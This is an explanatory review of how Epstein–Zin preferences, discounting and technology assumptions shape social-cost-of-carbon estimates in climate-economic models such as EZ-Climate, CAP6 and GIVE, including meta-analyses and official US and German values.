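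Under Epstein–Zin preferences, raising γ from a very low value to one that matches the equity premium increases the carbon price by about half. Under standard expected utility, raising γ to 7 also raises φ to 7, and the carbon price falls below $1 because the discount rate rises to about 11 per cent. The two kinds of preferences give the same price only when γ = 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

Daniel and colleagues also split the price into average damage, discounted at the safe rate, and a risk premium, which is the covariance between damage and the value of a dollar. The premium accounts for only about 10 per cent of the price. This share is smaller than the increase of one half, probably because a higher γ also raises the value of a sure future dollar, which they count under average damage. They suggest that the premium is small because the model averages tipping points with milder outcomes in each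 state, and because the planner knows all the probabilities.

A higher ψ raises the early carbon price because it lowers the safe return, from 3.8 per cent at ψ = 0.6 to 2.7 per cent at ψ = 1.2. Faster growth increases both damage and discounting, and these effects on the price nearly cancel when ψ is close to 1, so growth hardly changes the price if ψ stays at 0.9. Growth matters a great deal if the modeller adjusts ψ to keep the safe return fixed, because discounting then doesn't rise with damage.

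### Why the price falls

Daniel and colleagues give two reasons for the falling price: cheaper technology, and the gradual end of uncertainty, which makes early cuts valuable as insurance. The effect of technology is easy to calculate. With progress of 1.5 per cent a year, the price that would eliminate all emissions falls steeply:

| Year | Price needed to eliminate all emissions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $314 |
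| 2060 | $159 |
| 2100 | $87 |
| 2200 | $19 |
| 2300 | $4 |

A carbon price of $125 eliminates two-thirds of emissions in 2015, but after about 2076 it would be more than enough to eliminate all of them. The price must therefore end up lower than it started unless the planner removes large amounts of CO2 from the air. In DICE-2023, by contrast, the control rate starts low and rises, while the price of the backstop technology falls by only 0.1 per cent a year after 2050, so the planner moves up a nearly fixed cost curve.

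The published price also seems to fall faster than the planner's cost. The planner gives up a share of consumption to cut emissions, and consumption grows by 1.5 per cent a year, which almost exactly offsets technical progress. Eliminating all emissions would cost $4.8 trillion a year in 2015 and about $4.5 trillion in 2300. Emissions without policy are 57 per cent higher by then, so the price per tonne should fall to about $190, not $4. The faster progress in the 2019 version would lower this further, but the reported price still appears to reflect cost relative to income more than cost in dollars.

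The case for uncertainty as a cause is weaker. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2020), in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, test it in a model that runs in continuous time instead of a few long periods. They set γ = 7, ψ = 1.5 and ρ = 2 per cent, and compare three cases:

- If uncertainty about damage never declines, the carbon price rises throughout, because damage grows with the economy.
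- If uncertainty declines to zero over 300 years, the price still rises, but more slowly.
- If the planner can also remove CO2 from the air, the price rises until about 2200 and then falls, as removal reverses almost all past warming.

Olijslagers and colleagues think removal on that scale is unrealistic, but EZ-Climate also permits it. Its ordinary cost curve extends past a control rate of 100 per cent to about 215 per cent, where a special removal technology costing at least $2,000 per tonne takes over. By 2200, technical progress has cut the price of the first tonnes removed to about $19. Concentrations can therefore return to nearly 300 ppm on the path where bad news comes first.

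The missing capital stock can't explain the decline on its own, because the model of Olijslagers and colleagues also leaves out capital, yet its carbon price rises. The missing capital may help explain why the price in EZ-Climate starts so high, since the planner can invest only in emission cuts. The tipping point also contributes to the decline because, as in DSICE, emission cuts can no longer prevent it once it has happened. Allowing several tipping points makes the price start higher and fall faster.

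Olijslagers and colleagues also object that EZ-Climate's carbon price includes a reward for making future emissions cuts cheaper. They argue that governments should pay this reward as a temporary subsidy for renewable energy and set the carbon price to reflect only the harm from emissions. This is a sound point about policy design, but it doesn't explain why the price declines. The main case in the 2017 working paper leaves out this learning effect, and its price still falls.

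The dispute is partly about which number to call the carbon price. Olijslagers and colleagues plot the SCC, which keeps rising after emissions reach zero. The tax needed to keep emissions at zero is only the cost of avoiding the last tonne, which can fall while the SCC rises. The direction of the price over the next few decades matters more to governments, and the two models disagree less about it. In EZ-Climate, the price typically rises for a while before it declines. Olijslagers and colleagues add that firms are more likely to make long-lived clean investments if governments commit to a rising price.

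### CAP6

Adam Bauer, a physicist at the University of Illinois, developed a successor with Wagner and the climate scientist Cristian Proistosescu. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, call it CAP6. It keeps the tree, with decisions from 2020 onwards and a final date of 2250, but takes its main inputs from the IPCC's sixth assessment report:

- **Warming** is proportional to total CO2 emissions so far, with an uncertain ratio.
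- **Damage** comes from three published functions, one statistical, one based on detailed models of the economy and one that combines earlier studies. Each simulation picks one at random, so the planner is uncertain about which kind of estimate is right as well as about the numbers in it. A separate function adds losses from ten tipping points.
- **Costs** come from the IPCC's estimates for each technology. Bauer and colleagues use the top of every price range and count options that would save money as free.

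They set γ = 10 and choose ψ and ρ to give discount rates of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 per cent. The EPA uses the lowest three, with 2 per cent as its central rate. Bauer and colleagues also run a more pessimistic version called "no free lunches", in which every technology costs one price range more, so that free options cost $20 per tonne. Warming in 2100 on the optimal path is:

| Discount rate | Main costs | "No free lunches" |
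|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 1.3 °C | about 1.3 °C |
| 2% | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C |
| 2.5% | just under 2 °C | above 2 °C |
| 3% | above 2 °C | above 2 °C |

At a 2 per cent discount rate, the planner cuts emissions by about 85 per cent almost at once. With the higher costs, the cut is 70 per cent, although the 2020 carbon price is 20 per cent higher. At 1.5 per cent, emissions stop immediately. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy keeps warming below 2 °C at all three EPA rates. With the higher costs, this no longer holds at 2.5 per cent.

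The carbon price in CAP6 also falls over time, although emission cuts do not weaken. Bauer and colleagues attribute the price decline entirely to cheaper technology. Their main runs include no learning from past cuts and set the cost of removing CO2 from the air too high for large-scale use before 2100. However, the cost equation has the same form as in EZ-Climate, so the planner again pays out of growing consumption.

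Bauer and colleagues ran the model many times, varying the discount rate from 1.5 to 4.25 per cent, risk aversion (γ) from 3 to 15 and technical progress from 0 to 3 per cent a year. Before 2100, the discount rate explains most of the variation in the carbon price. After 2100, the speed of technical progress does, and high prices occur almost only when progress is slow. The discount rate affects warming and damage for much longer, because cheaper technology later cannot undo the warming from earlier emissions. Risk aversion explains very little of the variation in any of these results.

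Standard DICE-2023 finds the 2 °C limit worthwhile at a constant discount rate of 2 per cent, without Epstein–Zin preferences, which weakens the claim that treating climate change as a risk is what justifies the Paris targets. CAP6 supports the same target with newer inputs, but the case for it still depends mostly on the discount rate. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they fix this rate in advance, whereas in reality it would respond to the level of risk.

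### The cost of delay

Both models assume that the world adopts the best policy immediately. To measure the cost of waiting, Daniel and colleagues set emission cuts to zero in the first period of EZ-Climate, then calculated how much extra consumption people would need during that period to be as well off as under the best policy.

| Length of delay | Extra consumption needed in each year of the delay |
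|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 23% |
| 15 years | 36% |

The total cost of a delay grows slightly faster than the square of its length, because a longer delay raises the yearly loss and makes it last longer. Daniel and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1 trillion for a one-year delay and about $100 trillion for a ten-year delay. They warn against using the carbon price to measure this cost, because in EZ-Climate the price after a delay is lower than it would have been without one, even though people are much worse off.

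A newer study by Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, including Theo Moers, is *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*. It holds the carbon price at or near zero for a chosen number of years, then raises it to the optimal level. The optimal price for 2025 is about $190 per tonne. A ten-year delay costs about 4 per cent of consumption in each of those years, or $3.6 trillion a year. After the delay, the carbon price is higher than it would have been without one, the reverse of the 2019 result.

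The new loss from delay is still large, but as a share of consumption it is only about a sixth of the 23 per cent in the 2019 paper, even though the optimal carbon price is higher. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is better evidence that delay is costly than of how much it costs.

The benchmark also exaggerates the cost of delay because it assumes a policy that no government could carry out. EZ-Climate lets the planner cut two thirds of emissions immediately, without scrapping power stations early and with no limit on how fast industry can build replacements. In DICE-2023, such a limit holds the optimal control rate to 24 per cent in 2030.

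The new study's most useful result for policy is that cutting emissions by about 30 per cent during the delay, roughly half the optimal amount, avoids about two thirds of the loss and requires a carbon price of about $63. Partial action avoids this much because the first cuts are cheap. On EZ-Climate's 2019 cost curve, half the optimal cut costs only 9 per cent as much as the full cut. If every tonne avoided is worth the same, half the cut provides 67 per cent of the net gain.

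### Can a tree this small be trusted?

Olijslagers and colleagues object to the long periods and to the way the tree forces uncertainty to shrink. In EZ-Climate, six final states are possible in 2015 but only two in 2200, and no uncertainty remains by 2300. Scientists may not learn on this schedule. The likely range for climate sensitivity in the IPCC's 2013 report, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, was the same as in a well-known estimate from 1979. The working paper concedes that science may not find the true value in time to inform policy.

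In the continuous-time model, declining uncertainty lowers the initial carbon price and weakens early emissions cuts, and temperature settles almost half a degree higher. If the same holds in EZ-Climate, its assumption that scientists will eventually resolve the uncertainty makes today's price too low. The critics' strongest evidence against the falling price would then also support a higher price now.

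A tree with a last date also ignores some of the benefits of late cuts. As Bauer and colleagues explain, a model that ended in 2200 would count only ten years of benefits from a tonne avoided in 2190. Their model ends in 2250 because they assume that emissions reach zero by then even without new policy. Daniel and colleagues moved the last dates in EZ-Climate centuries later and found that the price hardly changed.

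EZ-Climate's omission of growth risk matters less at the ψ of about 0.9 that it uses than it would at the 1.5 that many other climate models use. In Jensen and Traeger's version of DICE, growth risk had no effect on the carbon price at a ψ of about 0.9.

The main defence of these models is that other researchers can understand, check and change them. Anyone can replace the damage function or the cost curve without rebuilding the rest, and the models run fast enough for the kind of testing that Bauer and colleagues did with CAP6. Bauer and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by T. F. Coleman and colleagues, which found that adding decision dates to similar models changed the results little. In EZ-Climate, shortening the first period from 15 years to 5 only lowers the 2015 price from $126.50 to $120.20. These checks suggest that the small number of dates matters much less than the assumptions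 about damage, discounting and technology.

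## How recursive utility shifts published estimates of the social cost of carbon

The effect of Epstein–Zin preferences on the SCC varies by model. These preferences raise the SCC fourfold in EZ-DICE, but in DSICE higher risk aversion lowers it when growth is the only risk and ψ is above 1. Economists have therefore pooled hundreds of studies to estimate the effect across the literature.

### A synthesis of 147 studies

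In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues screened more than 2,800 abstracts from three databases and kept 147 peer-reviewed papers from 2000 to 2020, with 1,823 SCC estimates. For each estimate they recorded 31 features, such as the discount rate, the damage function and the year of the emissions. They also noted whether the model departs from the structure of DICE-2016 in any of nine ways, including Epstein–Zin preferences, tipping points, damage to growth, and natural goods that money can't fully replace.

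The median estimate for emissions around 2020 is $39 per tonne of CO2, but a small number of very high estimates raise the mean to $132. Moore and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the estimates each feature explains, after removing differences between papers' averages.

Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies. The 48 who answered in full put the average SCC in the literature at $60 and their own best estimate at $142, and they divided the $82 gap among its possible causes. The table compares some of their answers with the statistical results.

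| Feature | Share of explained variation | Experts' share of the $82 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% | $13 |
| Damage to growth | 13% | $8 |
| Climate module | 7% | $3 |
| Damage function | 6% | $16 |
| Natural goods that are hard to replace | 5% | $13 |
| Extra weight on poorer people's losses | 3% | $6 |
| Epstein–Zin preferences | 1% | $4 |
| Climate tipping points | 0% | $7 |

The $13 for discounting is the sum of $9 for ρ and $4 for φ. More than half of the experts agreed that studies with Epstein–Zin preferences produce better SCC estimates, but they evidently don't think these preferences change the estimates much.

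Epstein–Zin preferences could have a large effect on the SCC and still explain only 1 per cent of the variation, because only 77 of the 1,823 estimates, about 4 per cent, use them. A feature that doubles the SCC adds about 6.5 times as much variation (in logarithms) when half of all estimates have it as when 4 per cent do. In the published estimates, giving extra weight to poorer people's losses more than doubles the SCC on average but explains only 3 per cent of the variation.

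The statistics also separate the effect of Epstein–Zin preferences from that of discounting, although modellers who adopt these preferences usually change the discount rate too. Moore and colleagues used the Ramsey rule to convert each study's preferences into an equivalent discount rate. Raising ψ from 0.69 to 1.5 lowers that rate, so the calculation probably attributes most of the resulting rise in the SCC to discounting. The effect left for Epstein–Zin preferences is then mainly that of γ. Hogan and Wagner's finding that ψ matters much more than γ suggests this effect should be small.

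### New preferences and new risks come together

In an earlier draft, Moore and colleagues compared groups of estimates directly and found a median SCC of $38 in models close to standard DICE, $57 in those with Epstein–Zin preferences and $180 in those with damage to growth. They reported that differences in discount rates do not explain these gaps. When they controlled for the other features of each study, the effect of Epstein–Zin preferences was still positive, but its range included zero.

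The $19 gap could easily come from something other than preferences. Economists mostly adopt recursive utility to study uncertain growth, uncertain damage or tipping points, so the same paper usually changes both the preferences and the risks. Comparing the full version of DSICE with its risk-free version at DICE's ψ, for example, would count the tipping point's effect as part of the effect of preferences.

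A cleaner test would solve one model twice with the same risks and change only the preferences. Even then, the answer depends on which standard preferences the modeller starts from. Suppose the new values are γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5:

- Starting from φ = 2/3, which matches ψ, the test isolates the effect of higher risk aversion.
- Starting from φ = 1.45, as in DICE-2016, it combines higher risk aversion with a lower discount rate.
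- Starting from φ = 10, which matches γ, it compares the new SCC with one that heavy discounting has almost eliminated, as happens in EZ-Climate under standard preferences.

A dataset that records only whether a study uses Epstein–Zin preferences mixes these comparisons. It also omits the gap between γ and 1/ψ and the amount of risk in the model, although the effect of the preferences depends on both.

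### Tol's larger dataset

Richard Tol has collected SCC estimates for two decades, and his dataset includes books and reports as well as journal articles. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, puts the central estimate at $200 to $250 per tonne of carbon, which is $55 to $68 per tonne of CO2. (The abstract gives $700 to $900 per tonne of CO2, because it multiplies by 3.67 where it should divide.)

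Tol's regressions use the values of ρ and 1/ψ instead of a yes-or-no label for Epstein–Zin preferences. Raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the SCC by $31 per tonne of CO2, and raising 1/ψ by 1 lowers it by $12 (both converted). Studies in which warming slows economic growth report an SCC $72 higher on average (converted).

By this measure, moving from the ψ of 0.69 in DICE-2016 to the 1.5 common in finance would add only about $10 to the SCC. Hogan and Wagner found that the same change added $107 in their model. The results differ partly because Tol fits a single straight line through studies with very different damage functions. Within a single model, a lower discount rate multiplies the whole SCC, so it adds most where the SCC is already high.

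The regressions have no separate variable for γ. The $12 is an average over standard and Epstein–Zin studies, so it can't show how separating risk aversion from intertemporal substitution changes the social cost of carbon.

Estimates also differ by author. Rick van der Ploeg and Christian Traeger have both built well-known models with Epstein–Zin preferences. After controlling for ρ, ψ and year of publication, papers by van der Ploeg report an SCC $48 below that of other authors, papers by Traeger $36 below (converted), and Tol's own papers $53 below. Modelling habits unrelated to preferences could produce differences this large. The base regression explains only about a tenth of the variation between estimates.

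### Two ways to correct the literature

Moore et al. and Tol both argue that the literature's assumptions differ from what experts believe, and try to calculate what the SCC would be if those assumptions matched expert beliefs.

Moore and colleagues converted the survey answers into probabilities that a good model should include each of the nine structural features. These probabilities average between 58 and 69 per cent, while each feature appears in between 2 and 23 per cent of the literature. The team drew about 1,800 combinations of features and discount rates from the experts' views and predicted the SCC for each using a random forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the published estimates into groups according to the features that best separate them.

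The resulting distribution has a mean of $283 and a median of $185 per tonne. Including all nine features instead of none doubles the median from $124 to $245, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is due to Epstein–Zin preferences. Few studies combine several of the features, and some combinations appear in no study. The method fills these gaps by averaging the nearest available estimates, so it can't show whether, for example, high risk aversion matters more when a model also has severe tipping points.

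The size of the correction is also uncertain. A simpler calculation that adds up the effect of each feature gives a mean of $633, and the earlier draft, which used the same 1,823 estimates, gave $467.

Tol thinks that some groups in the random forest are too small and doubts that the literature contains enough observations to estimate the effects of so many features. In *Meta-emulation*, he uses 14,152 estimates from 446 papers but only three assumptions: ρ, 1/ψ and the damage from 2.5 °C of warming. He measures how each assumption shifts the low, middle and high parts of the range of estimates, then replaces the literature's values for these assumptions with values from surveys and other meta-analyses.

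The correction for each assumption is its estimated effect multiplied by the difference between the two averages. In one survey, for example, experts choose a ρ about a third of a percentage point below the literature's average. Using their values raises the median SCC by $6 per tonne of CO2 and the 95th percentile by $28 (converted). A meta-analysis of experiments on people's impatience implies a larger correction, $25 at the median, but those experiments concern private choices over short periods.

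Surveyed experts roughly agree with the literature's values of ψ, but Tomáš Havránek and colleagues' meta-analysis of measured values finds a lower ψ, which would instead reduce the median SCC by $14 (converted).

With all corrections combined, the literature underestimates the SCC by about $8 at the median and $38 at the 95th percentile (converted), though the second figure has a standard error of $29. Tol's correction is far smaller than Moore and colleagues', partly because it omits the structural features they found most important.

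### The GIVE model

Researchers who prepare estimates for governments have mostly priced risk without Epstein–Zin preferences. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) built the best-known model of this kind, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), in response to recommendations by the US National Academies. Their paper, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, estimates the SCC for 2020 at $185 per tonne in 2020 dollars, with a 5–95 per cent range of $44 to $413.

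GIVE evaluates projections rather than searching for the best policy. It runs 10,000 possible futures, each with its own population, economic growth, emissions, climate and damage parameters. The emissions come from a survey of experts, who allowed for future climate policy. The model calculates the harm from an extra tonne of CO2 in four areas: deaths from heat and cold ($90 of the $185), farming ($84), energy use in buildings ($9) and sea-level rise ($2).

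Rennert and colleagues discount the harm in each future with the Ramsey rule, using that future's own consumption growth. They set ρ = 0.2 per cent and φ = 1.24, following a method that Newell, Pizer and Prest developed in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* to match evidence on interest rates and uncertain growth. The near-term discount rate is 2 per cent. Average growth to 2300 ranges from 0.17 to 2.7 per cent a year across the projections (the 5–95 per cent range), so the average discount rate over that period ranges from about 0.4 to 3.5 per cent.

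An example shows how uncertain growth affects the present value of climate damage. Suppose consumption grows by either 0.5 or 2 per cent a year for a century, with equal odds. A dollar received at the end of the century is worth 44 cents today in the slow case and 7 cents in the fast one. People end up 4.4 times as rich in the fast case, so if a tonne of emissions destroys the same share of income in both, it does $1 of harm in the slow case and $4.40 in the fast one. The present values are 44 and 31 cents, which average about 38 cents. Multiplying the average harm by the average value of a dollar would give 69 cents, which is too high because it ignores that most of the harm occurs when people are rich and a dollar is worth less.

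Because damages in GIVE rise with income, the model needs no separate climate beta. The monetary value of a death rises in proportion to a country's income per person, and farm losses rise somewhat more slowly.

This method does not set risk aversion separately. Its utility function is time-separable, so φ = 1.24 implies both risk aversion of γ = 1.24 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of ψ = 0.81. If a bad climate outcome made people 10 per cent poorer, an extra dollar would be worth 14 per cent more to them than before, whereas with γ = 10 it would be worth nearly three times as much. The method also gives no weight to bad news about later periods until consumption falls.

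Separating γ might not change the SCC much when growth is the only risk. In the example above, raising γ to 10 while keeping ψ at 0.81 would increase the 38 cents to about 43. A larger effect would require severe losses, and GIVE includes few of them. Its only tipping point is a rough version of rapid Antarctic ice sheet collapse. It also omits conflict, migration, and losses of labour productivity and biodiversity. Rennert and colleagues expect adding more kinds of damage and more tipping points would probably raise the estimate.

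The discount rate has a much larger effect. Rennert and colleagues started from the DICE-2016 estimate and changed one group of assumptions at a time:

| Step | SCC |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $44 |
| New growth, emissions and climate projections, with a 3% near-term rate | $59 |
| New damage estimates | $80 |
| 2% near-term rate | $185 |

The last step accounts for about three quarters of the increase. With a near-term rate of 1.5 per cent, the SCC would be $308.

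### Official values

For more than a decade, US agencies used the SCC to analyse over 60 major regulations. In 2022, the most common federal value was $51 per tonne. An interagency working group had calculated it from older versions of three models, including DICE, using a constant discount rate of 3 per cent. Rennert and colleagues point out that a constant rate implies no risk aversion, because a dollar counts the same in a rich future as in a poor one.

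The EPA's 2023 estimates have a median of $157, close to the $185 median from Moore and colleagues, but a lower chance of an SCC above $350 (17 per cent, compared with 27 per cent).

Germany's environment agency gives extra weight to losses in poorer countries. Its main estimate of the social cost of carbon is $223 per tonne, with ρ = 1 per cent, and it uses $777, with ρ = 0, as a sensitivity test. The difference between the two is larger than the effect of most risks studied in this literature.

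In January 2025, President Donald Trump disbanded the US working group by executive order and withdrew its estimates. In the same order, he told the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal permitting and regulatory decisions.
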